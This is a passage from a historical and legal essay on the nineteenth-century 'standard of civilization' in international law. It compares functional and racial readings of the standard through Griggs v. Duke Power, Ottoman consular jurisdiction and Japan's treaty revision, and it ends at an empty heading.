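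Grotius is Anderson's clearest example of someone writing an argument for an interested party. His cousin, a captain of the Dutch East India Company, had seized a Portuguese ship with a cargo worth three million guilders, roughly the yearly revenue of England. Grotius wrote a legal defense of the seizure, and one chapter of it became his famous argument for the freedom of the seas. Hobbes later argued that settlers could make hunting peoples live closer together, and Locke argued that Europeans could take land whose inhabitants did not make the best use of it. The Swiss jurist Vattel argued that confining American Indians within narrower limits accorded with nature.

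Anderson's evidence is that the justifications kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same, as one would expect of a pretext. But the writers lived in different countries over more than two centuries, and the fact that each reached a convenient conclusion does not show that any of them was insincere. Lai's objection about motives and consequences applies to Anderson too. Vitoria also rejected the Pope's grant as a justification, which an apologist for Spain would have had good reason to keep. Grotius was an advocate with a personal stake in the outcome, but he may still have believed in his client's case.

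These arguments give only limited support to the racial claim. They rest on trade, crimes against nature, population and the use of land, and a people could in principle escape each of them by changing its practices, for example by admitting merchants or farming more intensively. Vitoria called the Americans savages and Grotius spoke of barbarous customs, both with plain contempt, but nothing in these passages depends on a theory of inherited inferiority. This history is evidence of a hierarchy that served conquest, but it leaves open how much of that hierarchy was racial before the nineteenth century.

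Anderson also claims that the hierarchy outlived the word. As Koskenniemi summarizes the argument in a reply, *The Laws That Rule Us* (2025), "modernization" and "development" replaced "civilization", powerful states kept the final say, and without an authority to enforce it, international law "ceases to be law and becomes no more than opinion". Koskenniemi agrees with much of this but thinks Anderson chose too narrow a target. Anderson looks at diplomacy and the law of war, where powerful states often do as they like. Koskenniemi points to property, contract, jurisdiction and the legal form of the state itself. These spread across the world during centuries of European dominance, and he calls them "neither weak nor manipulable at will".

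His point also applies to the nineteenth century. Whatever the standard of civilization was, it supported working institutions such as the British consular courts in China. A government may give a false reason for setting up a court, but the judges, fees and appeals that follow are real, and the court can be hard to close.

In *Whose Civilization?*, the Chinese scholar Ge Zheng (2025) finds Anderson's approach unoriginal, since others had already traced international law through the idea of civilization and criticized its Western core. One of them was Georg Schwarzenberger, a twentieth-century theorist of international relations who, according to Chas (2025) in *Schwarzenberger, Ukraine, and the Standard of Civilisation*, connected the standard to the influence of power on law. Zheng still credits Anderson with exposing how a parochial idea could pass for a universal one. Zheng would replace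 that idea with an order built on dialogue and on a concept of civilization from the Chinese tradition. That proposal would have to answer the objection Zheng and Anderson both raise against Europe, that one tradition's concept cannot become the measure for everyone merely because its proponents think it generous.

### Case-by-case bargaining

The claim that there was no standard owes much to Koskenniemi's earlier work. Lai's account of diplomats settling each country's position separately draws on him. Lai reports the argument that any jurist who tried to extract a rule from this practice was bound to fail. Lawrence came close to admitting this in 1901, when he left each case to the powers that had to deal with it.

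As Lorimer described it, recognition was an act between two states, and a country that obtained it from one was in the same position as before toward all the others. The great powers sometimes acted together, as in 1880, when several of them recognized Romania at once by presenting identical notes. Commercial treaties usually followed such a step. But the powers had to arrange this cooperation again each time, and their interests often clashed.

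Bargaining of this kind can still follow a pattern, just as an employer who hires one worker at a time, with no written policy, may end up hiring nobody from a certain part of town. In 1883 Lorimer observed that full recognition had so far existed only between Christian nations. The powers had admitted the Ottoman government to the concert of Europe 27 years earlier, but he evidently did not think this had brought it full recognition. Unconnected bargains would be unlikely to produce such a result unless something the excluded countries shared kept affecting the outcome.

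Power is one possible explanation, since the strongest states were Christian, but it does not explain Romania. Romania was weak enough for the Congress of Berlin to make it exchange territory in 1878, yet two years later it received the kind of recognition that China, with a vastly larger population, did not have. Strategy may explain this better, because the great powers had reasons to want independent states on former Ottoman land. A shared religion and a European population could also have made it easier for them to see Romania as one of their own. Koskenniemi's account is compatible with any of these explanations, so it can show that there was no rule, but not that race or religion played no part.

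Lai describes the role of civilization in power politics as "window dressing", but he also thinks the vocabulary gave other countries hope. It legitimized colonization and divided the world into two parts with different legal consequences, yet it also suggested that countries that achieved civilization, however that was defined, might be rid of consular courts, fixed tariffs and one-sided trade privileges. That hope would have been foolish if the word had placed no limit on what European governments could do. But if a minister has said for thirty years that foreign courts will go when the local ones improve, the other side can try to hold him to it.

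This is why the claims about pretext and vocabulary are difficult to separate in practice. Even if nobody believes a stated reason, it can still put its author at a disadvantage when the other party satisfies it. Evidence about outcomes, rather than the jurists' vagueness, would show whether that disadvantage was large enough to change what European governments did.

### Biology and improvement

In *Capitalism As Civilisation* (2020), the legal scholar Ntina Tzouvala treats civilization as a way of arguing in which lawyers tie a community's legal standing to its internal government and move back and forth between two positions. According to what she calls the "logic of biology", an unchangeable difference keeps non-Western peoples from ever being equals. According to the "logic of improvement", they can become equals by carrying out the right reforms, which she identifies with the institutions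 of capitalism.

Lorimer moves between racial exclusion and conditions for entry on a single page. He suggested that the Turks might not even belong to the progressive races. In the next sentence he wrote that if Japan kept up its rate of progress for another twenty years, Europeans might have to decide whether it deserved full recognition. This can be explained without accusing him of hypocrisy, since he had both ideas available and used each where he thought it fit. Readers who find only racial exclusion in the nineteenth-century texts and readers who find only conditions for entry may therefore both be quoting the same author accurately.

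Tzouvala explains the two positions by the way capitalism expands. Because it has no natural limit, it pushes into every region and creates a demand for the same property rights, contracts and courts everywhere. But it draws regions in on unequal terms and leaves some of them poorer, and that inequality seems to need a justification. She cites India, which made about 25 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and under 3 percent in 1880. A share can fall because output has grown elsewhere, so these figures alone do not measure how much industry India lost, but the fall was steep and much of it took place under British rule.

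Tzouvala's evidence comes mainly from close reading of legal texts. Rohini Sen (2021), in *Reading and Readings of Capitalism as Civilisation*, describes the method as a reconciliation of Marxism and deconstruction, and says it places the "dynamic of difference" within the expansion of capital. The phrase is Anghie's name for the way lawyers mark a society as backward and then undertake to make it conform. Tzouvala also examines omissions. In 1949, for example, the Soviet judge Krylov, on the International Court of Justice, referred to the general principles of law that nations recognize, leaving out the word "civilized", which appears in the Court's statute.

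Tzouvala also finds the pattern in recent politics. At the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, a journalist from Ivory Coast asked the French president, Emmanuel Macron, about a Marshall Plan for Africa. Macron replied that Africa's challenge was "civilizational". He proposed security pacts with France, better infrastructure and public–private partnerships. She finds it paradoxical that he described such a deep problem but prescribed ordinary investment.

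Her account explains the standard by linking it to capitalism, and that explanation fits some jurists better than others. Westlake wanted a government under which Europeans could trade and mine. Gong's list also includes property and commerce. But Lorimer spent far more pages on creeds than on markets. He wrote that Semitic peoples had always had a better law of contract than of personal status. If he had wanted above all to open the world to capital, this should have counted in their favor, but he gave it no weight. Religion and race seem to have mattered to him for their own sake.

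A theory with two logics is also hard to test, because almost any passage will fit it. If a jurist excludes a country, that counts as biology, and if he sets conditions, that counts as improvement. We cannot tell from texts alone whether the conditions were genuine. Better evidence would come from a country that carried out the reforms and was still refused equal treatment, or from one that gained it without reforming.

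## How the two readings can be told apart

Scholars who argue about the real basis of the standard of civilization do not always mean the same thing by the phrase. It can refer to any of four things:

- the stated criterion, which is the condition that the people in charge announce;
- the motive, which is what those people want when they adopt or apply the condition;
- the deciding factor, which is whatever would have changed the outcome if it alone had been different;
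- the effect, which is who ends up inside and who ends up outside, whatever anyone intended.

Suppose a town's grain exchange admits new traders only if they keep sound accounts. The members adopted the rule because some immigrant dealers were undercutting them, and they guessed that few of these dealers would meet it. They do not dislike immigrants and would have been just as glad to keep out dealers from the next village who undercut them. The secretary is supposed to inspect the books but rarely has time, so he admits anyone a member vouches for. After ten years he has admitted forty traders, two of them immigrants.

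Suppose an exchange's stated criterion for membership is sound accounts, its motive for restricting entry is high prices, the deciding factor is knowing a member, and the effect is that almost no immigrants belong. Each of these facts comes from different evidence. The rulebook gives the criterion, and the members' letters might give the motive. Finding the deciding factor requires comparing applicants, which might show that an immigrant with chaotic books and a friend on the exchange got in, while a local with perfect books and no friends did not. A count of the members gives the effect, but on its own it would wrongly suggest that the secretary turned people away for being immigrants.

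Gong's five requirements mostly describe stated criteria, whereas Anghie's claim, as Lai reports it, is about motive, so both can be partly right. The full functional reading says that European governments demanded capacity, cared about it and based their decisions on it, and that the unequal effect was a by-product of Europe's head start. The racial reading says that descent or the wish to rule was the motive, the deciding factor or both. The record of admissions and refusals bears most directly on the deciding factor.

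### Griggs v. Duke Power

Judges face the same problem when an employer's rule looks neutral but keeps out mostly one race. The leading American decision is the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), about a power plant in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were black. Until July 1965 the company openly kept black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than any job in the other four departments. In 1955 it had begun to require a high school diploma from anyone it newly assigned outside Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act began to forbid employers to discriminate by race, the company also began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests for jobs outside Labor. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have stopped about half of them.

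The date looks suspicious, but the lower courts found that the company had not adopted the requirements in order to discriminate, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand. The company was even paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school.

The justices held that this did not save the requirements, because Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". A requirement that disproportionately shut out black applicants was lawful only if the employer could show that it was related to job performance. Duke Power had not meaningfully studied whether its requirements were, and a vice president testified that the company had adopted them because it thought they would improve the general quality of its workforce. The Court wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

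A historian can test each demand Europeans made of other countries by asking whether a state needed to meet it in order to keep a treaty or protect a foreigner. Working courts clearly served those purposes, but a ban on polygamy is much harder to justify this way. The test doesn't require guessing what ministers privately felt. A demand that fails it counts against the functional reading but does not establish the racial one, because people also adopt useless requirements out of habit or carelessness. In Griggs v. Duke Power, the US Supreme Court likewise ruled against an employer's job requirements without finding that the employer meant to discriminate.

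Lawyers still disagree about what an unequal effect proves. Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, workers in these cases have first had to show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would shut out fewer people. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel attacked the usual understanding of this rule. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that an unequal effect should matter only when it strongly suggests hidden intent. The agency that enforces Title VII has since moved to withdraw its guidance on justifying tests, although employers remain liable under the statute itself, according to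 the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a case that raises the opposite problem, a motive without an overall effect. Walsh (2026) reports in *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?* that Asian-American parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, claim that neutral-looking admissions rules for selective schools discriminate against their children. The question is whether the parents must first show that Asian-American students as a group did worse than their share of the applicants would predict. Federal appeals courts have split on this question.

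No one can now question Victorian foreign secretaries, so the best evidence about the standard is what governments did. Five questions help to sort that evidence.

### Does meeting the criterion bring admission?

If the standard was a test of reciprocity, a country that built working courts and kept its treaties should have won equal treatment within a reasonable time, and a country that did neither should have had to wait. If it was a racial hierarchy, a country that made these reforms should still have been denied equal treatment or been given new conditions to meet.

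At Duke Power before 1965, a diploma could not get a black worker out of the Labor department. The first black worker to leave it did so in August 1966, five months after charges against the company had gone to a federal agency. He had started there in 1953 and met the requirement of a high school diploma, but the charges may also have helped him, and the dates alone cannot show which got him the job.

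Late admissions pose the same difficulty. If a government reforms its courts, wins a war and then gets rid of its foreign judges, either the reform or the victory could have been decisive. A delay of a few years also fits both readings, because careful partners would want to see the new courts at work and prejudiced ones would want to stall. Both readings predict the continued exclusion of a country that never reformed, so such cases can't distinguish them. Japan, which reformed and fought, is the main case for this test. The Ottoman Empire is also relevant because it gained admission in 1856 but foreign courts remained there.

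### Can a people of any descent meet it?

If the standard measured capacity to govern, some non-European governments should have passed and some governments of European descent should have failed, whereas if it measured descent, non-European governments would have failed however well they governed. Tzouvala found both ideas in the jurists' writings and calls them the logics of improvement and biology, but the evidence used here is which states were admitted as civilized.

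Unequal outcomes do not settle whether the standard was a test of reciprocity or a racial hierarchy. In North Carolina in 1960, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of black men had finished high school. When another employer used a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, 58 percent of white applicants and 6 percent of black applicants passed. The Supreme Court traced such gaps to segregated schools, and recalled the fable in which a stork and a fox are offered milk in a vessel only one of them can use. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, objects that it is hard to think of any job qualification that does not affect some group unequally.

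Her objection also applies to the nineteenth century. A body of law that grew up in Europe would be easier for European countries to apply even if nobody cared about race, so both readings can explain why nearly all the countries Europe refused were non-European. American courts faced a similar problem in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other workers mostly white. In 1989, as the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Supreme Court ruled that these figures alone were not enough and that the workers had to identify the practice that caused the disparity. For the standard of civilization, that means asking which requirement kept each country out.

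The treaties may partly explain why a state fell short of the standard. When a treaty fixed a government's import duties at a low rate, the government had less money for judges and police, much as segregated schools had left black workers without diplomas. Such failures were real and can be cited in support of the functional reading, but the powers that complained of them had helped cause them.

Haiti, Liberia, Hawaii and Ethiopia are the test cases, since each had a non-European government and some form of recognition. One such case is enough to refute the claim that descent was an absolute bar to recognition. It would not show that descent didn't matter, because a black or Asian government might still have had to do more than a white one to gain the same standing.

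### Does the penalty fit the failure?

The functional reading predicts a remedy roughly proportionate to a state's defect. If its judges could not handle a marine insurance claim, foreign merchants might get a special commercial court, with local judges sitting on it, until the ordinary courts improved. That defect would not justify fixing the country's tariffs or taking its land. The racial reading predicts a penalty that extends well beyond the defect, usually to something the stronger side wanted anyway.

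The American argument over business necessity shows how much the result depends on the strictness of the test. The Supreme Court in Griggs called for a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the job. The Office of Legal Counsel would accept a practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost every consular court passes the looser test, since it plainly helped British merchants. To pass the stricter one, Britain would have had to show that nothing milder would have protected them. The stricter test seems right here, because we are asking whether the need to protect foreigners explains the penalty, and it doesn't explain a heavy penalty if a much lighter arrangement would have met that need.

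A consular court with narrow powers fits both readings, because it protected foreigners and also marked the host as inferior. A disproportionate penalty is better evidence, but mostly of greed, since Britain could have wanted low tariffs from any country too weak to refuse, whatever the race of its people. Treaties with African rulers help tell the two readings apart, because European powers accepted those rulers' consent as valid for giving away land.

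### Are insiders who fail treated alike?

The weakest point in Duke Power's case was its treatment of white employees. Those hired before the diploma rule stayed in the better departments without diplomas, performed satisfactorily and won promotions. Over sixteen months in 1965 and 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of white promotions as of the white workforce. The company could answer that these men had proved themselves on the job, but that would imply that experience was a better guide than a diploma, and the company had given its black workers no chance to get the experience. Even the appeals court, which upheld the requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose, exempted black workers who had joined the Labor department before the rules existed, since white workers hired at the same time had never had to meet them.

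The functional reading predicts that a European or American government that cannot protect foreigners will lose some of its standing, or at least that other states will discuss taking it away. The racial reading predicts protests and compensation but no change of status. This is probably the most telling of the five tests, because the failure is the same and only the state that failed differs.

Two reasons other than race could explain why an established member escaped punishment for a failure. Its record may make one failure look like an accident, as with Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, or it may be too strong for anyone to punish. The best comparison is therefore between a member and an outsider of similar strength that failed equally often. The United States, where mobs attacked Chinese and Italian residents, can be the member in this comparison.

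### Who judges, and with what interest?

In Griggs, the employer had to defend its requirement before independent judges. A country seeking admission to the family of nations had no such court, as Lorimer pointed out, and some of the powers judging it earned money or held territory because it had not met their conditions.

On the functional reading, the powers' interest in their verdicts gave them a reason to get the facts right, as a bank's interest in a loan gives it a reason to find out whether the borrower can pay. Governments with different interests should therefore have reached similar views of the same country, and changed them when its courts changed. If the standard was a pretext, a government's verdict on a country should have changed when the government's own interests did, perhaps because it needed an ally or had lost its trade there, even if the country's courts had stayed the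 same.

The powers gave up their courts in China and Siam at different dates, and a historian can compare each date with the condition of the local courts and the interests of the government that was leaving. When reform and a change of interest arrive together, the result fits both readings. The comparison also reveals little about sincere racial belief, because a jurist who thought a people incapable of lawful government would have given the same verdict whether he stood to gain or lose. A steady refusal against the judge's own interest would therefore point to prejudice more than to greed.

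## The Ottoman Empire: admitted to the European system in 1856, still under foreign courts

In 1856 the great powers admitted the Ottoman Empire to the European system, declaring that it shared in European public law, although it had not yet carried out most of the reforms that Europeans asked of it. It later carried out many of them, but foreign consuls went on judging their countrymen on Ottoman soil until the First World War, and their governments gave up the right for good only in 1923.

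### What Article VII granted

The declaration came in the Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War. Britain, France and Sardinia had fought on the Ottoman side against Russia. The Spectator, a London weekly, printed Article VII on May 3, 1856. In it six monarchs admitted the Sublime Porte, as Europeans called the Ottoman government, to "the advantages of the public law and system (concert) of Europe". They also promised to respect the empire's independence and territory, and jointly guaranteed that promise. Under Article VIII, if the Porte and a signatory quarreled, they had to let the other signatories try to mediate before either used force. Neither article mentioned courts or consuls.

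Contemporaries described the grant loosely. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, a member told the Commons on May 5 that Turkey had been "received under the common law of Europe". He listed this among the war's gains, along with the fall of Sebastopol and the neutralization of the Black Sea.

Later textbooks usually took Article VII to mean that Turkey became a subject of international law for the first time. *The Treaty of Paris and Turkey’s Status in International Law* (1943) examines a rival view that the legal scholar Smith put forward in 1932. Smith argued that Europeans had for centuries made treaties with the Ottomans and applied international law to them, so the article only admitted Turkey to the group of European states that dated from the Vienna settlement of 1815.

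The older record supports Smith up to a point. The Ottoman peace with Russia in 1774 gave the agents of Moldavia and Wallachia the protection of the law of nations, and a treaty of 1791 gave the same protection to Austrian and Ottoman ministers. But Lord Stowell, a British admiralty judge of that period, held that Ottoman subjects did not have "exactly the same Law of Nations with ourselves", and concluded that his court should not hold them to the full rigor of that law. Later lawyers instead cited this difference as a reason to take cases away from Ottoman judges.

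The German jurist August Heffter came close to the functional reading in 1855, when he wrote that international law applied more loosely, according to how much reciprocity one could expect. In the French edition of 1866, he credited Article VII with bringing Turkey into the communion of European public law. In between, the Ottomans had signed a peace treaty, which is not much evidence of how well they reciprocated.

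The powers had strategic reasons to sign the treaty. Britain and France gave the balance of power as their chief motive when they allied with the sultan in 1854. Reform also played a part in 1856. Davison (1963) recounts in *Reform in the Ottoman Empire, 1856–1876* that the British, French and Austrian envoys met Ottoman ministers throughout January to work out a reform edict. They pressed the Ottomans to finish it before the peace conference opened, so that Russia would have no hand in it. The edict's text at World History Commons promises to reform the prisons and to abolish "everything that resembles torture". The powers signed the treaty at the end of March, too soon for anyone to have checked such promises. The empire therefore gained admission by announcing reforms at a time when its allies wanted it inside.

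### How a grant became a burden

The strong sultans who granted the first capitulations were extending a practice already in use at home. Islamic law was for believers, and Christians and Jews living under the sultan had self-governing communities, called millets, which applied their own laws. It was a small step to let foreign merchants do the same. *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire*, a chapter in *Exporting Legality*, traces this freedom partly to a belief that unbelievers were unworthy of Islamic law, which suggests that the arrangement was at first insulting to the foreigners, if to anyone.

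The French capitulation of 1740 shows how the privilege worked. Disputes among Frenchmen went to their ambassador or consul, who decided them by French custom. A dispute between a Frenchman and a local person went to the cadi, the Ottoman judge, who could not hear it until the French interpreter arrived. If a Frenchman quarreled with another European, the two could take the matter to their ambassadors, and no Ottoman official could force them into his court. In the preface Sultan Mahmud called himself emperor of powerful emperors and "the shadow of God on earth", which suggests that he did not grant these privileges as a defeated ruler.

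Non-European states also obtained capitulatory rights from the Ottomans, including Brazil, Mexico and Persia, a Muslim state that was itself under capitulations in the nineteenth century.

At first each sultan had to renew the grants, and he could refuse if a nation's merchants had abused them. Augusti (2011), in *From Capitulations to Unequal Treaties*, explains how the sultans lost this power. In 1740 France secured its privileges in a treaty that bound the Porte as a contract, and most-favored-nation clauses then extended the benefit to other states. By the end of the century, though foreigners' privileges had hardly changed on paper, European governments were insisting that the sultan could not end them without their consent.

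The number of foreigners also grew. Boerescu's *Mémoire sur la juridiction* quotes an 1862 note by the Ottoman statesman Ali Pasha on whether foreigners might own land. Ali Pasha recalled that the immunities were first meant for a few merchants who lived apart in certain ports, traded only wholesale and had little to do with the inhabitants. Immunity for a few dozen wholesalers limits a government's authority much less than immunity for people who own houses and shops all over the capital.

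The number of courts also grew, and the powers did not always help to simplify the system. In 1820 they agreed orally to send disputes between foreigners of different nationalities to a mixed committee of three judges. In 1864 a French appeal court at Aix-en-Provence ruled that no written text obliged French citizens to appear before the committee, and the consular courts took over these disputes. British judges also claimed jurisdiction over cases in which the victim was an Ottoman subject. In *Rex v. Lawson*, Judge Grain conceded that by custom such cases went to Turkish courts, but did not think the custom had annulled a treaty privilege.

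*The Ottoman Empire, the Origins of Extraterritoriality, and International Legal Theory* argues that European and American jurists came to class China, Japan and other states as "semi-civilized" partly by studying Ottoman consular jurisdiction.

### Ottoman reforms and European refusals

An edict of 1839 opened the period of reform known as the Tanzimat, or reorganization. A partial criminal code followed in 1840 and a partial commercial code in 1850, and Ottoman officials later revised both using French codes as a guide. The government set up an appeal court in 1874, proclaimed a constitution in 1876 and issued codes of procedure in 1879. From 1840, local and foreign traders also sat together on mixed commercial councils. These councils are close to the limited remedy that the functional reading predicts. The consular courts continued to operate alongside them.

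At the Paris congress in 1856, Ali Pasha asked the powers to end the capitulations. He complained of "a multiplicity of governments in the Government" and gave ten arguments, most of them about how badly the consular courts worked. He said their judges favored their own countrymen and delayed verdicts, which often went unenforced. Ottoman police could not search a foreigner's house for evidence. Foreign witnesses refused to appear, and Ottoman subjects claimed foreign nationality to choose their court. His last argument was that the sultan had granted the capitulations and could withdraw them.

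That last point was the weakest, given the binding form that France had obtained in 1740. The others are strong because they apply the European standard to the Europeans. Gong's list requires courts that give justice to foreigners and natives alike. An Ottoman shopkeeper robbed by a sailor had to sue before the sailor's consul, and might reasonably doubt that he would get justice there.

The powers answered that the Ottoman legal system was not ready. They urged more reforms and promised a conference in Istanbul on extraterritoriality, which they never held. They kept the consular courts alongside Article VII, although Augusti points out that the article had removed the courts' premise that the country lay outside European public law.

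In 1881 the Ottoman foreign ministry tried again with a circular to the embassies. All of them rejected it, this time because the sultan could not annul treaties without the other parties' consent. This was a respectable legal argument, but it did not concern the quality of Ottoman courts. The empire had to keep its treaties like any other member of the system, and these treaties denied its courts the jurisdiction over foreigners that other members' courts had.

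### Abolition in 1914 and the end at Lausanne

Some powers became more flexible about the capitulations when they wanted something from the Ottomans. Austria-Hungary agreed to modify them in 1909, in its settlement over Bosnia, which it had just annexed. Italy agreed in 1912, in the peace that left it with Libya.

On September 9, 1914, a few weeks into the First World War, the Ottoman government told the embassies that the capitulations would end on October 1. Genell (2026), in *From Law to Force*, describes parades and newspapers that hailed "independence" and the end of "slavery". Ottoman officials and lawyers had pursued abolition since 1856 through legal reform and international law, and she sees the decision as a turn from negotiation toward power. The Porte explained it more mildly, as a wish for "judicial, economic, and fiscal liberty of action", and offered to conclude new commercial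 treaties, according to *Attitude of Turkey* (1914), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Colonist.

Germany and Austria-Hungary protested, and so did Britain, France and Russia, though the two sides were at war with each other. The United States replied that it did not recognize any Ottoman right to set the capitulations aside (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador*, 1914). *Attempt of Turkey to Abrogate the Capitulations*, a comment in an American law journal that year, mentions a precedent from the Franco-Prussian War, when Russia repudiated the clause of the Treaty of Paris that barred its warships from the Black Sea. At a conference in London in 1871, the powers restated the rule that treaties need consent, and then gave Russia what it wanted. They held the Ottomans to the same rule without making a similar concession.

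Germany, by then the Ottomans' ally, gave up its privileges in a treaty of 1917 under which Germans in Turkey and Turks in Germany would have the same legal protection as natives. Austria did the same soon afterwards. But *Kapitülasyonların kaldırılması*, a Turkish thesis on the abolition of the capitulations, records that they came back into force after the Ottoman surrender in 1918. Soviet Russia renounced the old Russian privileges in 1921.

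Peace talks opened at Lausanne in November 1922, after Mustafa Kemal's army had defeated Greece, which Britain had supported. The Turkish delegate, İsmet Pasha, argued that the capitulations violated sovereignty and modern law. He listed the codes Turkey had modeled on European ones since 1856 and said it had recently secularized its courts completely. The president of the commission on foreigners answered that Turkish justice "has not yet been able to give proof of its worth". The commission wanted foreign judges, among other guarantees, and İsmet Pasha walked out in February 1923.

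In the compromise that followed, Turkey agreed to employ Western legal advisers for a few years, with no judicial powers, and to let foreigners' home courts decide matters such as marriage and divorce. The treaty of July 24, 1923 abolished the capitulations "in every respect". The first article of an accompanying convention on foreigners' rights made those rights subject to "complete reciprocity", in the text of the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Conditions of Residence and Business*. If a country denied Turks one of the rights, its own nationals lost that right in Turkey.

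### Courts, religion and profit

Foreigners' fear of Ottoman courts had a basis. After 1856 judges were supposed to accept the testimony of Christians, but according to Blaisdell, in *European Financial Control in the Ottoman Empire*, a provincial governor could nullify the rule by pressuring the judges. A Christian merchant could not rely on a court that discounted his testimony. Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador in 1914, wrote that the thought of Turkish prisons made the foreign residents' "flesh creep", and he thought they had good reason. These dangers explain why foreigners wanted some protection, but not why it had to extend to cases with Ottoman victims, or why the powers never held the conference that might have established what was still missing.

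Better courts also do not easily explain why the Allies dropped their demand for foreign judges between February and July 1923. *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire* acknowledges Turkey's military strength and the Allies' reluctance to fight again, but concludes that legal reform and the promise of more were probably decisive. Yet Turkey closed its religious courts only in 1924, adopted a civil code on the Swiss model in 1926, and replaced its code of civil procedure in 1927. Its courts can hardly have changed much during those months. The promises may have made the concession easier for the Allies to defend at home.

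Religion affected how Europeans judged the courts. The commission's president objected that some Turkish laws were based on religion, and Lord Cromer, who had governed Egypt for Britain, mocked Muslim scholars for trying to reconcile seventh-century principles with "the civilized practices of the twentieth century". Lorimer's belief that no reform could make a Muslim state an equal was an extreme version of the same suspicion. But Persia's privileges are hard to explain by religion or race, and so is the survival of consular privileges in Romania and Serbia, which were Christian. Prejudice probably made European governments more willing to believe the worst of Ottoman judges. Yet Germany renounced its privileges in 1917, though the Turks' religion had not changed since 1914.

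Profit is the simplest explanation of why the privileges lasted so long. Around the time of Lausanne, British residents outside official service submitted a memorandum, *The Capitulations*, to explain what abolition would do to their "liberties" and to "British trade generally". They stood to lose both, and may have cared about more than trade. The governments' conduct is more revealing. In September 1914 the German embassy in Washington released a message from Berlin, printed as *Three Entente Powers and Turkey*, according to which Britain, France and Russia had offered to accept abolition if the Ottomans stayed neutral. Germany had an interest in spreading this story, but the chapter in *Exporting Legality* also describes Ottoman attempts to trade neutrality for abolition. If the offer was real, the Allies were willing to let Ottoman judges try their subjects in exchange for Ottoman neutrality.

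The Ottoman record counts, though not conclusively, against the functional reading, in which compliance should have brought admission. The empire joined the European system through promises and an alliance, and Turkey got rid of the foreign courts after winning a war. A defender of the standard can still argue that the reforms in between were incomplete, and Blaisdell's evidence about the governors supports this. But the defender cannot show that any power ever inspected the local courts, found them adequate and gave up its own for that reason.

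## Japan: reform, war and the end of foreign courts in 1899

Japan ended foreign courts on its territory in 1899, twenty-four years before Turkey did. In the preceding decades it had done nearly everything Western governments asked of it. If the standard ever worked as a test that any state could pass, it should have worked that way for Japan, so the order of events matters.

Foreign courts came to Japan with the commercial treaty that the American consul general Townsend Harris negotiated after he arrived in 1856. Shahabuddin's *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law* (2019) recounts that Harris backed his demands with rules from the law of nations, and that the Japanese officials hardly knew what he was referring to. By 1873 Japan had unequal treaties with sixteen states. Sokolowski's history of legal exchange between Japan and Germany, *100 Jahre juristischer Austausch mit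 Japan*, reports that customs agreements held Japan's duty on most imports at 5 percent while the Western powers charged 20 percent, and that the Japanese government had to rely on its land tax to make up the difference. The treaties had no end date, so Japan could change them only if the other side agreed.

In 1868 the Meiji Restoration replaced the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had signed the first treaties, with a new government in the emperor's name. Its leaders had fiercely attacked the shoguns for signing, yet as soon as they took power they declared that they would honor the treaties, as Zachmann (2014) points out in *Does Europe Include Japan?*. Keeping treaties they hated and had not made was good evidence that they would honor Japan's agreements, but it did not help much. For years the Western powers, and Britain above all, answered requests for revision by saying Japan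 had not yet reached the required standard of civilization.

### The Iwakura mission

In December 1871 the government sent an embassy abroad under Iwakura Tomomi, with several of its most important men, including the future prime minister Itō Hirobumi. They were to study Western politics and explain why Japan wanted new treaties, and they expected to win the argument by appealing to international law. Lai traces this confidence partly to a Chinese translation of an American textbook, which Japanese readers also used. The translator, the missionary W. A. P. Martin, had rewritten a positivist work in the language of natural justice, which made the law of nations look as fixed as the order of nature.

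In Washington the secretary of state, Hamilton Fish, was sympathetic but would do nothing of substance. Iwakura had to declare that consular jurisdiction would end only after Japan had issued a modern code based on the best Western laws. The European governments were less friendly. Their treaties contained most-favored-nation clauses, so they claimed whatever Japan might give the Americans in exchange for a better treaty, and they meant to keep all their old privileges.

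Germany was the only country the embassy visited twice. On March 15, 1873, Bismarck, the chancellor who had founded the German Empire through three wars, gave the visitors a dinner and told them that courtesy between states was an illusion. Great powers cited the law of nations when it served them and used force when it did not, he said, while a small state could keep every rule and still live under threat. The Japanese also heard Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian field marshal, tell the German parliament much the same thing, and copied his words into their records. Neither man was neutral, since both had made their careers by war. But they were describing how their own side behaved, and Japan had just seen the European governments do something similar with their treaty clauses.

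In 1872 the writer Fukuzawa Yukichi, who was close to Japan's leaders, still called international law a principle of heaven. Six years later he wrote, "A few cannons are worth more than a hundred volumes of international law." Japan was less innocent than it is usually pictured. *The encounter of Japan with the community of civilized nations* describes the usual picture as one of a good pupil who followed the teacher without question, but Lai quotes a Japanese scholar's view that the embassy came home seeing international law as a set of technical rules that would help whoever handled them skillfully.

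In 1874 the Japanese government sent troops to Taiwan after people there had killed 54 shipwrecked sailors from the Ryukyu Islands. Its French legal adviser, Gustave Boissonade, supplied the argument that China did not effectively govern that part of the island. In 1876 the government used warships to obtain a treaty from Korea that contained some of the same one-sided terms that Japan was trying to escape.

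### New codes and a constitution

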